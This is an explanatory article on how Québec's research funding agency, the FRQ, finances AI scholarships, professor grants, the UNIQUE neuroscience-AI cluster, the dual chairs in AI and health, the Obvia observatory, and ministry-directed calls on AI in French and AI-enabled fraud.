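# Fonds de recherche du Québec funding for artificial intelligence research, training and scholarships

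## The FRQ and the general competitions that fund AI researchers

The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ) is the Québec government's research funding agency. It awards scholarships to students, grants to professors and longer-term funding to research centres, in fields from engineering to the arts. AI researchers can compete for this money on the same terms as chemists or historians. Mila, the Québec AI institute in Montréal, is one of Canada's three national AI institutes. IVADO is an AI research and training consortium that Université de Montréal leads with four other Québec universities. Both also receive money directly from governments, outside the FRQ. Dollar amounts are Canadian.

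### One agency, three sectors

A law that took effect on 1 June 2024 (S.Q. 2024, c. 16) merged Québec's three research funds, for nature and technologies (FRQNT), health (FRQS), and society and culture (FRQSC), into a state corporation, the FRQ. The old funds became its sectors, each with its own vice-president for research. The Chief Scientist of Québec, who advises the government on science, is automatically the FRQ's chief executive. Rémi Quirion held both posts in the first year after the merger. The FRQ reports to the Minister of Economy, Innovation and Energy.

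The FRQ awarded $334.5 million in 2024-25, according to its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025). Of that, $56.1 million came from partners such as ministries and charities, and $17.5 million covered the indirect costs of research (host institutions' overheads). Health was the largest sector at $126.1 million, though $22 million came from the provincial health insurer for a single programme of salary awards. Nature and technologies had $89.9 million, society and culture $74.7 million, and cross-sector programmes $43.9 million. Training took $83.1 million, a quarter of the total. The rest went to research careers and prizes, research groupings, and projects.

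Those sums supported 4,872 scholarship and internship holders and 116 regular research groupings. Most of the scholarships were for graduate study, with 2,310 at the doctoral level and 1,003 at the master's level. Another 364 went to postdoctoral researchers.

AI research spans all these categories. A doctoral student in machine learning will usually count under training in nature and technologies, while a hospital team using the same methods may count under health. The funded projects that the FRQ publicised that year included François Leduc-Primeau's work at Polytechnique Montréal on AI that uses less energy, along with projects on tree swallows, rural emergency rooms and the paradox of beauty.

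### Types of award, and who chooses the topic

The simplest award is the scholarship, which goes to a student or postdoctoral researcher for a project they have proposed. Professors in their first three years can apply for a new-professor grant, and those with more than six years' experience can lead a team project. NOVA, a joint programme with the federal government, is for professors between those two stages.

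A strategic cluster (*regroupement stratégique*) is a large, long-term group of researchers from several institutions who share a multi-year grant for staff, equipment, training and small internal grants. One example is UNIQUE, a centre that combines neuroscience and AI. A chair funds a research programme led by a named professor. In a concerted action (*action concertée*), a ministry or other partner sets the research question and helps fund the work, and the FRQ runs the competition.

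For an AI researcher, the practical difference is often who picks the topic. In an open competition, the researcher does, and a committee ranks the proposals. The FRQ counts 81% of its 2024-25 awards, or about $271 million, as support for "free and fundamental" research of this kind. Partners contributed about 17% of the total, but their share does not correspond to the other 19%, because some partners help pay for scholarships whose subject the student chose.

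Other funding is tied to specific subjects or government priorities. In 2024-25 the FRQ and the Ministry of Higher Education set up five Québec research chairs on fixed subjects. One covers AI and digital technology in French, so it would not suit an AI specialist proposing work on optimisation theory. The immigration ministry worked with the FRQ on a $1.2 million research network on immigration and integration, partly to inform the ministry's policies. The nature and technologies sector reported investing about $57 million in government priorities during the year, including research tied to the province's innovation zones.

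The two kinds of funding overlap somewhat. Clusters and research teams choose their own questions, but some receive supplements from SQRI2, Québec's research and innovation investment strategy for 2022 to 2027. The FRQ gave strategic development supplements to 188 groupings in 2024-25. The society and culture sector missed its target for these supplements because of a budget cut, so even researchers who set their own agenda depend to some extent on the government's plans.

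### How a scholarship works

The merged agency has harmonised its scholarship rules across the three sectors, so a computer scientist and a medical researcher now apply under nearly the same conditions. The FRQ's *Master’s Research Scholarship 2027-2028 (B1)* (2026) and *Doctoral Research Scholarship 2027-2028 (B2)* (2026) set the rules for the current round. Doctoral applications closed on 29 September 2026 and master's applications on 1 October, and the FRQ will announce the results at the end of April 2027.

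**Eligibility.** The degree must lead to a research thesis, which rules out professional master's programmes. Applicants for the master's award need an undergraduate average of at least 3.55 in nature and technologies, B+ in health, or A- in society and culture. They may have completed no more than three full-time terms of the master's before 1 May 2027. The doctoral award has a limit of 14 terms and no minimum average.

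Canadian citizens and permanent residents with a valid Québec health insurance card may use the award outside the province. Foreign students and Canadians without the card can also compete if a Québec university has admitted them or a supervisor there has agreed to take them on. They must stay in Québec, except during university breaks and approved research travel of up to 180 days a year.

Applicants choose both the sector and the review committee, and the FRQ will not transfer an application sent to the wrong one. The choice takes some care in AI, where a project on reading medical scans might plausibly go to either computer scientists or health researchers. At the master's level, the committee gives 50 points for academic record and achievements, 45 for the proposed research and 5 for presentation. At the doctoral level, it gives 55 points for the project and 45 for the record. An application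 needs at least 70% to be considered for an award, and the number of awards depends on the budget.

The master's scholarship is worth $20,000 a year for up to six terms, and the doctoral scholarship $25,000 a year for up to twelve. These amounts have not changed since the previous round (FRQ, *Bourses de maîtrise en recherche 2026-2027 (B1)* and *Bourses de doctorat en recherche 2026-2027 (B2)*). The FRQ pays in three instalments a year, one per four-month term.

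A student who finishes a bachelor's degree in spring 2027 could begin a research master's at Université de Montréal that September, with a supervisor at Mila. If the student applied for a master's scholarship in autumn 2026 and won, they would receive $40,000 in six instalments of about $6,667, ending in summer 2029. They would then have to win a second competition for the doctorate. If the values stay the same, the doctoral scholarship would pay $100,000 in twelve instalments of about $8,333, ending in summer 2033. One person can therefore receive at most $140,000 over six years by this route.

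Timing can reduce the sum considerably. If the student had started the master's in September 2026 and applied a few weeks later, two terms would have passed before the scholarship took effect in May 2027. In nature and technologies, the FRQ subtracts those terms from the six it will pay for, leaving four instalments worth about $26,667 in total. In the health sector, the same student would lose nothing, because the six payments can fall anywhere in the first nine terms. Doctoral students also have more leeway. Their twelve payments can fall anywhere in the first fifteen terms, so a student can win the award after a full year of doctoral study and still collect all of it.

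### Holding other awards and working

Nobody can hold two FRQ training awards at once. Under the rules of use the FRQ (2026) drew up in June 2026, subject to the minister's approval, a student who is offered a scholarship by one of the three federal research councils must accept it. If the FRQ award is worth more per year, the FRQ pays only the difference. If the FRQ award lasts longer, the agency pays for the extra terms after the federal money ends, unless the federal award is worth at least as much in total.

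The first of these provisions now has much less effect. Ottawa raised its scholarships from 1 September 2024 (Government of Canada, *Le gouvernement du Canada annonce les détails de la bonification des bourses*, 2024). The FRQ still made up the difference for 328 students in 2024-25, which it described as the last year it would do so. The federal master's award is now $27,000 for twelve months and is not renewable (Nipissing University, *Canada Graduate Research Scholarship*), while the FRQ's is $20,000.

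The extra terms still matter when a student wins both awards. If the student at Mila wins both at the start of the master's, the federal award pays $27,000 in the first year and the FRQ pays $20,000 in the second, for a total of $47,000. For the student who applied late, a four-term FRQ award totals $26,667, which is $333 less than the federal scholarship, so as the rule is worded, the FRQ would pay nothing.

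Students can combine the scholarship with most other income, including private-sector scholarships, internal university awards and supplements from a supervisor. The FRQ sets no limit on hours of paid work or internships, as long as the supervisor approves and the research does not suffer. A doctoral student could therefore work part-time at an AI company and keep the full award.

Partners can raise the value of a scholarship for students whose projects match their interests. Applicants select the relevant partners, and each partner judges the project's relevance only after the FRQ has decided to make an award. In the doctoral competition, Québec's national library and archives (BAnQ) supports research on how AI affects libraries and archives, and its foundation may add a supplement. Other subjects have much higher fixed rates. The Alzheimer Society of Canada's partnership brings a doctoral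 award to $43,000 a year for three years, and a separate competition with the climate consortium Ouranos, under the FRQ's *Règles du programme de bourses de formation en partenariat* (2026), offers $40,000 a year for up to nine terms. Machine learning students whose work doesn't interest a partner receive the standard $25,000.

### Grants for professors

In nature and technologies, the sector where most machine learning research would fall, the FRQ arranges its project grants by career stage. The first is the FRQ's *Research Support for New Academics* (2026), for professors less than three years into their first regular post. It pays up to $30,000 a year for two years in the Montréal and Québec City areas, and up to $40,000 elsewhere in the province. The university must free the professor from at least a quarter of normal teaching duties. Reviewers score the project out of 60, its potential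 impact out of 20, and the applicant's leadership and engagement out of 20. The pass mark is 80%, higher than for scholarships.

Applicants can also request up to $50,000 for equipment. They have to address whether a shared computing platform could meet the need instead, which is especially relevant to AI researchers who want to buy a server.

Professors three to six years into the job can apply for the FRQ's *NOVA* (2026), which the agency runs with the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), the federal science council. NSERC pays $45,000 a year and the FRQ $30,000, for up to three years, so a full grant comes to $225,000, of which the FRQ provides $90,000. The FRQ also pays the university an extra 27% of its share for indirect costs, and equipment money is available on the same scale as in the new-professor grant.

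A NOVA applicant needs a second researcher from Québec and at least one from another province or territory. A young professor at Mila, for example, might apply with a colleague in Montréal and another in Toronto or Edmonton. The team may include people from outside science and engineering, such as a philosopher or a lawyer, but research costs outside those fields cannot exceed 30% of NSERC's share of the funding.

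A Montréal professor who won both grants in turn would have $285,000 for research over five years of funding, excluding equipment, with $150,000 of it from the FRQ. Neither grant is renewable. After six years, the next step is the team research project. A professor can lead only one application a year across the three programmes, and someone who holds one of these grants generally has to wait until its final year to lead another.

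Part of this money also reaches students. The FRQ reports that researchers with its grants for free and fundamental research spent $63.2 million on trainees and research staff in 2023-24, and $45.9 million on everything else. The trainees included 2,503 doctoral and 2,053 master's students, although the agency warns that one person can draw support from several grants. The doctoral figure is close to the number of doctoral scholarships awarded the following year. A student at Mila who never wins a scholarship may still get part of their income from the FRQ through a supervisor's grant.

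## The first AI programmes: neuroscience and health, 2018 to 2023

Before it had any AI programmes, the FRQ already funded some health researchers who used AI. Dang Khoa Nguyen of Université de Montréal, for example, held a general career award for senior clinicians, and the health fund (FRQS) publicised his work on AI and epilepsy in its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2018-2019*. That year the fund listed AI and health as an emerging field, alongside precision medicine and nanomedicine, but reserved no awards for it. A year later the fund had a dedicated programme, with money from the economy ministry. In neuroscience, the nature and technologies fund (FRQNT) used its existing strategic-cluster competition to create a research centre, UNIQUE.

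### UNIQUE

UNIQUE (Unifying Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence in Quebec) has more than 80 regular and collaborating researchers, some of them outside the province. Its members use machine learning to study the brain and use neuroscience to design AI systems.

Université de Montréal leads the centre with six partners: Université Laval, McGill, Polytechnique Montréal, Université de Sherbrooke, Concordia and the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS). According to UNIQUE's *Funding and partnerships*, it also has support from Mila, from the research internship organisation Mitacs, and from four programmes, including IVADO, under the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, a federal fund for large university projects. The page gives neither the year nor the amount of the FRQNT grant, but UNIQUE was awarding its own scholarships by 2022-23.

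UNIQUE divides its research into four areas, and Mila researchers co-lead three of them. Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, co-leads research on higher-order cognition with the neuroscientist Paul Cisek. Doina Precup co-leads learning with Yves De Koninck, and Guillaume Lajoie co-leads neural networks with Bratislav Misic. Andrea Green and Flavie Lavoie-Cardinal lead perception and control. Three task forces work across these areas on data platforms, technology innovation and ethics.

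According to UNIQUE's *Become a member*, the FRQNT defines a regular member as a professor at a Québec university who does at least half their work within the cluster's mandate. The fund considers regular members' CVs when it evaluates the cluster. UNIQUE asks applicants for published work that combines AI and neuroscience, and for evidence that they collaborate with existing members or could do so.

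### How a cluster passes money on

UNIQUE offers scholarships of $10,000 to master's students, $15,000 to doctoral students and $20,000 to postdoctoral researchers, for one year only. The master's award is half the annual value of the FRQ's own master's scholarship.

In the latest round on UNIQUE's list, 26 people took up awards and three declined. At the published rates, the awards taken up cost $345,000. Each student has two supervisors, often from different disciplines. Hugo Delhaye, a psychology student, is measuring the curiosity of people and AI agents as they play Super Mario Bros. Anaïs Rourre is looking for signs of consciousness in people who cannot respond. Some projects are much closer to ordinary machine learning. Vedant Shah, whom Bengio and Lajoie supervise, works on metacognition in large language models, roughly their ability to assess their own thinking.

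A few students have won more than one award. Hamza Abdelhedi received a master's award in 2023-24 to compare how people and neural networks recognise faces. He later won a doctoral award to study decision-making, again with Karim Jerbi as one of his supervisors.

The cluster also funds professors. UNIQUE budgeted for seven one-year pilot projects of up to $40,000 each, partly to help its members win larger grants elsewhere. In one, Paul Masset of McGill is working with Precup and Matthew Perich on how brains and algorithms learn from rewards over different timescales. In another, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel's team is using AI to guide brain stimulation and alter what people perceive. UNIQUE also budgeted up to $40,000 for each of three shared technology platforms. One is a facility at Université de Montréal for magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity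 produces.

Running all of these competitions in one year could cost UNIQUE up to $745,000. That is well above the $500,000 a year that the FRQ now offers a mature cluster, even before staff costs, so partners' contributions must be important. UNIQUE credits its 2024-25 scholarships to the FRQNT cluster programme, its universities and federally funded partners, but does not give each one's share.

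Other benefits, such as the yearly symposium on neuroscience and AI that UNIQUE Students organise, are harder to price. The 2024 symposium took place over three days in May in Québec City.

### Cluster rates and renewal

In the 2026-27 FRQ competition, an emerging cluster could apply for $250,000 a year for two years and a mature cluster for $500,000 a year for six years, according to McGill University's *Strategic Clusters 2026-2027 from FRQNT* (2025). For a mature cluster with 80 researchers, the grant would be about $6,000 per researcher a year, which is too little to run a laboratory but can pay for things that members share.

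Earlier clusters probably received close to the higher rate. In 2019-20, the FRQNT spent $2 million on four clusters that included ethics among their research themes, an average of $500,000 each. It supported 36 clusters that year, with more than 1,870 members, and spent $27.0 million on clusters and smaller research teams combined, according to its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2019-2020*.

The fund also reported that clusters had $30 in funding from outside the FRQ for every dollar the FRQ granted them, against a target of at least $25. This ratio is the closest thing to a published measure of how well the cluster programme works, but it does not show how much the FRQ's money added, because successful professors would bring in federal grants whether or not they belonged to a cluster. It also covers every field, from chemistry to computing.

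The three funds gave every centre and strategic cluster they supported an extra year of funding because of COVID-19 (Scientifique en chef du Québec, 2023). For the 2026-27 round, letters of intent were due in May 2025 and full applications that November. The FRQ has since announced $257.4 million in scholarships and grants for the year (McGill Reporter, *McGill researchers receive $16 million from the Fonds de recherche du Québec*). It is unclear whether UNIQUE applied for a new grant or won one. Its site lists its scholarship, pilot-project and platform competitions as closed. The FRQ's strategic plan for 2025 to 2028 still favours this kind of grant, giving priority to research groupings (FRQ, 2026).

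Mila supports UNIQUE but does not lead it. Mila also receives funding directly from the province, including a $36 million grant it announced for research and talent. IVADO's AI and Neuroscience Research Cluster is separate from UNIQUE and is not an FRQ strategic cluster. IVADO (2026) opened that cluster's first call in September, with up to $25,000 for short projects that develop, test or integrate AI tools for neuroscience. One aim is to build software that converts different kinds of brain data into a form AI models can use. Teams must finish by 31 March 2027.

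### The first awards for AI in health

The health fund first supported individual researchers rather than centres. In 2019-20 it obtained three years of extra money from the economy ministry for research on AI and digital health. The first call funded one research chair and eight research-scholar awards, which help pay the salaries of researchers in universities and hospitals. All the scholars were at the most junior level. Along with the awards, the fund gave seven grants to help researchers set up their work, according to the FRQS's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2019-2020*.

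That year the three funds also paid for three projects on using AI and big data against doping, in partnership with the World Anti-Doping Agency. They classified the projects under demographic change and ageing.

A second call in 2020-21 supported six more research scholars, listed with their subjects in the FRQ's *Lauréats et lauréates de la programmation IA en santé*. Among them, Michaël Sauthier proposed a real-time system to help doctors treat children with respiratory failure, and Bouchra Nasri planned to monitor the public health risks of climate change. Elsa Rousseau's subject was the links between gut microbes, nutrition and heart health.

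Another of the six, Eilif Muller, models how the cortex learns and what goes wrong in neurodevelopmental disorders. He also supervises students with UNIQUE scholarships. A researcher in this area could therefore receive salary support from the health fund and support for trainees from an FRQNT cluster, even though the two funds had separate programmes.

In April 2021 the province extended the health programme by giving the FRQS another $10 million, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Fonds de recherche du Québec* (2021). The stated aims were to encourage new researchers and to give public bodies and companies access to people with AI skills.

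### Dual chairs

The 2020-21 competitions also introduced the dual chair, which an AI specialist and a health or life-science specialist hold jointly. There were two in that round and three more in June 2023.

| Round | AI specialist | Health or life-science specialist | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | Rita Noumeir, ÉTS | Philippe Jouvet, Université de Montréal | Systems that help clinicians make decisions |
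| 2020-21 | Eric Granger, ÉTS | Simon Bacon, Concordia | Changes in health behaviour |
| 2023 | Mathieu Blanchette, McGill | Éric Lécuyer, Montréal Clinical Research Institute | RNA regulation and treatments based on RNA |
| 2023 | Amal Zouaq, Polytechnique Montréal | John Kildea, McGill | Information buried in cancer patients' records |
| 2023 | Kaleem Siddiqi, McGill | Keith Murai, McGill | The structure of brain cells at the nanometre scale |

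The 2023 chairs cost $4.5 million, with support from the economy ministry. Each pair receives $1.5 million over three years, or $500,000 a year. A mature cluster with dozens of members receives the same amount each year, and a full NOVA grant provides $75,000 a year.

The main reason for pairing the professors is training. Both chairholders supervise each trainee, who is supposed to learn enough of the two fields to work in either. When the 2023 chairs began, FRQS (2023) forecast that the two rounds would train more than 60 students and postdoctoral researchers, or about 12 per chair.

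The chair held by Murai, a neuroscientist, and Siddiqi, a computer scientist, is a good example of what the FRQ wanted. They set out to build AI and computer-vision tools to analyse the three-dimensional shape of brain cells and how their parts fit together. Limited knowledge of this structure is one obstacle to treating Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions. The chair's goals, listed in the FRQ's *Un financement novateur de trois chaires doubles en Intelligence artificielle en santé* (2023), include detecting subtle changes in the early phases of such diseases and helping to develop therapies.

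Siddiqi argued that existing AI models would not be enough, because they were built mainly to classify images or detect things. The chair needed models that could represent relationships between structures and connect them to biological processes. This is a harder problem than labelling a scan as healthy or diseased, and its clinical benefits are further away.

The collaboration began when a student taking classes from both professors insisted that they meet. They now share lab space, and Siddiqi hopes their trainees will find it natural to learn computer science and neuroscience at the same time. The chairs began recruiting on 1 July 2023, according to McGill University's *$4.5 million for three FRQS Dual Chairs in Artificial Intelligence and Health*. That account describes plans from the start of the work and lists no trainees or publications. If the three years of funding also began that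 July, they ended in mid-2026.

Kildea and Zouaq's chair has a more immediate use in cancer care. Doctors' notes on patients often repeat old information, sometimes with errors, and leave important details scattered across the file. The two planned to use language-processing software to organise the notes and write summaries suited to each patient. Kildea brought access to hospital data, and Zouaq brought the AI expertise.

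### The team programme and the $9 million

In 2023 the health fund also invited larger teams to apply. The application form, the FRQS's *Regroupement Intelligence artificielle et santé* (2023), required one co-director from AI and one from the life sciences, plus six to ten other researchers. At least half the team had to come from AI, which would have ruled out a hospital's medical team that added only one machine learning expert. Members also had to represent at least two Québec universities.

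The winning teams were to work somewhat like small clusters. Applicants had to explain how they would choose projects to fund, share equipment and staff, run an annual conference and give students a role in governance.

Pierre Fitzgibbon, then the economy minister, announced a further $9 million for the FRQS's AI programme on 27 September 2023. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Intelligence artificielle en santé* (2023) lists new chairs and multidisciplinary teams among the uses of the money. The funding was also for researchers who could help carry out a strategy on access to health data, and for AI courses for health care workers. With the 2021 grant, it brought the government's announced support to $19 million.

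The government did not set how much of the $9 million would go to any of these uses, and it is unclear how much went to teams or whether the FRQ created more dual chairs. The three chairs of June 2023 predate the announcement, so they did not result from it. There is also no published evaluation of whether the health programme improved care or led to research that would not have happened otherwise. The results in the FRQS's 2019-20 report are mostly counts of awards. That year the fund supported the careers of 512 university researchers, including the recipients of the nine new AI and digital health awards, against a target of 440.

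The fund also worked with France's Health Data Hub, a public body that helps researchers use health data. In November 2023, a joint committee chose two French-Québec projects in the second round of their call for projects on AI and health (Health Data Hub, *Deux nouveaux lauréats pour la seconde vague de l’AAP “IA et Santé”*, 2023).

The team programme was a targeted call for 2023 and the French call was a separate competition, so neither opens every year as the scholarships do. The FRQ has continued to support AI chairs in other ways, including six that IVADO (2025) launched across its partner universities. The general competitions remain more dependable for a hospital researcher with a new AI project, as they were for Nguyen before the special programmes began.

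## Research on AI and society, from the 2018 workshop to the calls of 2025 and 2026

The FRQ began planning research on AI's effects on society before it had a programme for AI in health. On 27 March 2018, Québec's research funds and Université de Montréal held a workshop in Montréal on a "world observatory" for the social impacts of AI and digital technology. The workshop led to Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies, a research network that has since won $22.5 million from the FRQ. The FRQ has also awarded smaller amounts for research on subjects that ministries chose, such as AI in French and AI-enabled fraud.

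### From the workshop to Obvia

Nearly 100 people from government departments, civil society groups, the AI sector and all of Québec's universities attended the workshop, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Québec lays the groundwork for a world observatory on the social impacts* (2018). They discussed what the observatory should study, who should govern it and how to pay for it. The organisers expected AI to affect every sector of the economy, and they mentioned concerns about jobs, security, democracy and privacy. The project built on the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for the responsible development of AI.

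Rémi Quirion, the Chief Scientist, said the observatory would show Québec's leadership in socially responsible AI. Marie-Josée Hébert, Université de Montréal's vice-rector for research, hoped that work in the humanities and social sciences would "instill confidence in the future." That is a slightly awkward goal for a research body, since its research might give people reasons to be less confident, and Obvia's later work has been quite critical.

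In May 2018, the funds opened a competition to create an observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology. A project led by Université Laval won, although Université de Montréal had co-hosted the workshop. Université Laval announced the grant of $7.5 million over five years on 3 December in *L'Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018). According to McGill, the FRQ provided the money in partnership with the economy ministry. Nearly 160 researchers planned to take part. Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations who headed Laval's Institute of Applied Ethics, became the scientific director. She said that the Montréal Declaration would guide the observatory's research (Université Laval, 2018).

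### The second grant and the seven themes

In October 2023 Obvia announced a second grant, of $15 million for 2023 to 2028 (Université Laval). The grant doubled Obvia's income from the FRQ to $3 million a year, six times what a mature strategic cluster can now receive. Langlois said the money would support new research teams, students and early-career researchers, and efforts to improve digital literacy and involve the public in debates about AI. When Obvia launched its new programme in January 2024, economy minister Pierre Fitzgibbon said its work would help public decision-makers deal with AI governance (Université Laval).

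Obvia's membership has grown almost as fast as its budget. By October 2025, it had more than 290 researchers from the social sciences and humanities, science and engineering, and health. They work at 23 universities and colleges in Québec, according to Obvia's *Our mission*. The first grant came to about $9,400 a year for each researcher who planned to take part, and the second comes to about $10,300 a year for each current member. As with UNIQUE, this covers only shared costs and small grants.

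Obvia has seven research themes:

- ethics, governance and democracy
- law, cyberjustice and cybersecurity
- industry 4.0 (the automation of production), work and employment
- education and empowerment
- sustainable health
- arts, media and cultural diversity
- digital sobriety and the socio-ecological transition, which includes AI's environmental costs

Two or three researchers lead each theme. They also helped write Obvia's *Status Report on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2025), which reviews recent research and debates in their fields.

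Around the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Obvia helped launch coalitions on inclusive AI governance and on the environmental sustainability of AI. It also joined a network on AI at work with the French research institute Inria, the International Labour Organization and the OECD.

### Obvia's own competitions

Like UNIQUE, Obvia passes on part of its grant through competitions. Its first call, *Appel à projets innovants (2019-2022)* (2019), offered $500,000 over three years. In the sixth round, Obvia awarded nearly $900,000 to six projects, or about $150,000 each. By then it had given more than $4 million to 35 teams, and it planned a seventh round for autumn 2025 (Obvia).

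The $4 million is about 18% of the two FRQ grants, although the second grant had about three years left. The average award in the sixth round was more than twice the size of a new-professor grant in Montréal, but each Obvia team has to share its award among three to nine researchers.

Several sixth-round projects deal with problems that small organisations face when they start using AI. Vincent Gautrais of Université de Montréal leads one with Alloprof, a charity that helps Québec pupils with schoolwork. His team is writing an internal AI policy for Alloprof that other non-profits and small businesses could adapt. The policy is meant to help these organisations comply with the law and use AI securely and ethically.

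Joé T. Martineau of HEC Montréal and her team plan to design rules for how a professional order, one of the bodies that regulate professions in Québec, uses AI when it inspects its members' work. The team includes computer scientists from three other institutions.

A project at Université de Sherbrooke is about T-Top, a robot that can talk with older people and encourage them to take part in social life. Mélanie Levasseur and François Michaud lead a team of nine studying how such a robot might affect care and social relationships. The other three projects concern health data sharing, data sharing in cities, and AI's effect on the skills people need at work.

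An international committee chose the projects. Obvia says the programme encourages early-career researchers to participate. Four of the six teams also include at least one established member who co-headed an Obvia theme in 2025. Sébastien Gambs, who co-headed the law theme with Gautrais and Anne-Sophie Hulin, is on two of the teams.

### What the research has found

Obvia announced the six projects before they had any results, so its older work gives a better idea of what the funding produces. In 2021 Christian Lévesque and colleagues reported on automation in Canada's aerospace industry. They found that companies needed to do more than buy the technology, because they also had problems with training and managing the change. Another group prepared a white paper on AI and data in food production, which covers how AI might raise productivity and reduce environmental damage.

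The 2025 status report includes law researchers' findings on Law 25, Québec's 2021 privacy law, which has rules on profiling and automated decisions. Some observers consider it stricter than European law on points such as privacy impact assessments. The researchers reported that few small and medium-sized businesses complied with it. Even so, they thought it had made industry take personal information more seriously, and some companies were applying its rules across Canada.

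They were also sceptical of laws that leave companies to work out the details. Much of complying with the European Union's AI Act, for example, is writing internal policies and documenting that staff follow them. A company might then choose whichever measure of fairness makes its system look best. Large companies can probably handle the paperwork, but small ones may struggle, which is one reason a ready-made policy like the one for Alloprof could be useful.

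These are mainly reviews and legal analysis, and they do not measure how often companies misuse fairness measures or how much harm results. They are examples of work that the FRQ gets from Obvia and would be unlikely to get from a machine learning cluster.

### Advice to the federal government

Obvia has used this research to advise governments. In October 2025 it responded to a federal consultation on Canada's AI priorities. In *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, Saba and Langlois (2025) argued that Canada was much better at AI research than at putting AI to use. They cited Statistics Canada figures showing that only 12.2% of businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2025.

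They attributed this partly to a lack of trust. In a survey they cited, 40% of Canadians thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 83% of people in China. They told Ottawa that better communication would not be enough, and that trust would depend on transparent systems, public participation and accountable organisations.

Obvia made seven recommendations. It asked the government to:

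1. include the social sciences in AI governance
2. invest in people's skills
3. require AI governance to take account of the environment
4. involve citizens in ethical decisions
5. protect Canadian culture and media and make them easier to find online
6. protect data and make public digital projects transparent
7. lead on standards for disclosing the use of AI

The second recommendation drew directly on a report that Tania Saba, Anne-Marie Hubert and Myriam Bernet had written for Obvia that January. They called for new standards that would give workers more recognition for their part in the changes AI brings. In the first recommendation, Saba and Langlois wanted Canada to preserve and expand research capacity in the social sciences and humanities. That is also in Obvia's interest, since many of its members work in those fields.

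It is unclear whether Obvia influenced the federal government to adopt any of these ideas. The submission is an example of provincial research money paying for advice to the federal government.

### The chair on AI in French

The FRQ's society and culture sector also funds research on AI through concerted actions with ministries. The largest such award on AI and society is a chair on AI and digital technology in French, held jointly by Jonathan Roberge of the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS) and Destiny Tchehouali of Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM).

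The chair runs from April 2024 to March 2029 and is worth $1,889,831, according to the FRQ's *Action concertée*. Of this, $401,774 covers the universities' indirect costs. That leaves about $298,000 a year for research, roughly three-fifths of what a dual chair in AI and health receives. The award can be renewed once.

The money came through the Québec Research Chairs programme, which the Ministry of Higher Education sponsored with new funds from the March 2023 provincial budget. The FRQ's *Programme de Chaires de recherche du Québec* (2023) offered three chairs related to the French language. The other two were on the state of French in Québec and on making scientific work in French easier to find. Each required two holders from different disciplines and institutions.

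The ministry's concern was that developers design most AI outside the French-speaking world and train it largely on material in other languages. It set three themes for the chair:

- **The industry.** The holders must describe how people develop and use AI in French in Québec, and compare this with the situation in other languages.
- **Social issues.** Examples in the call include jobs for French speakers, copyright, privacy, disinformation and linguistic bias in AI systems.
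- **Public policy.** This includes regulation, governance and whether the public finds AI acceptable.

The holders could spend most of their time on copyright or bias, for example, as long as they addressed all three themes. They also have to raise more money for their projects, train students and send the ministry an annual report.

### The call on AI-enabled fraud

In 2025 the Ministry of Public Security and the FRQ issued a much narrower call, for research on fraud against individuals in which AI makes the scheme possible, more effective or harder to detect. For example, scammers can use cloned voices and deepfakes to pose more convincingly as a grandchild in trouble.

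Police in Québec recorded 38,118 fraud offences in 2023, up from 15,179 in 2014. Reported losses across Canada reached $638 million in 2024. These figures cover fraud of every kind, so part of the task was to find out how much of it involves AI. Applicants had to address three needs:

1. Describe AI-enabled fraud in Québec, including its scale, its methods, its victims and the people who commit it.
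2. Examine the strengths and limits of what governments and other organisations do about it, in Québec and elsewhere.
3. Anticipate how advances in AI could change such fraud, and identify better responses.

On 11 June 2025, after the call had opened, the FRQ corrected an inconsistency in the call's budget without giving researchers more money. In the first version, *Fraudes envers les particuliers facilitées par l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the total was $200,000 including indirect costs, but the detailed rules allowed $200,000 for research plus 27% for indirect costs, which makes $254,000. The FRQ changed the total to $254,000 to match.

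The FRQ funded one project, VIGIA, which its full title describes as a watch on AI-enabled fraud. Benoit Dupont of Université de Montréal leads it. He receives $100,000 a year for research from 15 February 2026 to 14 February 2028, and the university receives another $27,000 a year, according to the FRQ's *Fraudes facilitées par l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

The field changes quickly, so some of the methods Dupont documents at the start of the two-year project may be out of date by the time his final report is due in 2028. The call partly allows for this by requiring a study of future developments, and the ministry can hear about the work earlier, at twice-yearly meetings.

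On 1 September 2026, the FRQ and Tunisia's higher education and research ministry invited joint projects on "advanced digital technologies" for inclusive, sustainable and smart development (Jobet (2026), in *Lancement de l'appel à projets conjoints Tunisie-Québec*). AI research would presumably qualify, although the call's title does not mention it. Québec teams can receive up to $45,000 a year for three years, according to the FRQ's *Appel à projets conjoints Tunisie-Québec formulaire budgétaire* (2026). Preliminary applications closed on 1 October.

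### Should ministries choose the questions?

The main argument for these calls is that governments need answers to particular questions that researchers may not study on their own. A fraud specialist might prefer to develop a general theory of online deception, which would interest more journals than a count of cases in Québec, but the Ministry of Public Security needs the count to decide where to direct prevention and policing. Regular meetings also make officials more likely to read the results.

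The main argument against them is that they can limit the questions researchers ask. In the competition for the French-language chairs, applicants first had to pass a relevance review. Of its 100 points, 60 were for fit with the stated objectives and needs, 20 for likely effect on public policy, and 20 for plans to share knowledge and work with partners. An excellent proposal on a different question would probably have failed before the scientific committee saw it.

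Researchers have more protection once they pass that stage. A scientific committee set up by the FRQ ranks the full applications, which needed a score of at least 80% to receive funding in the chair competition. In the fraud call, the FRQ, rather than the ministry, approves the research report, and it withholds a quarter of the final year's grant until then. Peer-reviewed articles must be free to read as soon as they are published, which would make it hard for a ministry to suppress an unwelcome finding.

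Researchers still face some pressure. The FRQ can suspend payments to a researcher who refuses to attend the follow-up meetings, in which the ministry takes part, and a team that hopes for another contract may be reluctant to embarrass its sponsor. Neither the chair nor the fraud project has finished, so it is too early to say whether this pressure has affected their conclusions.

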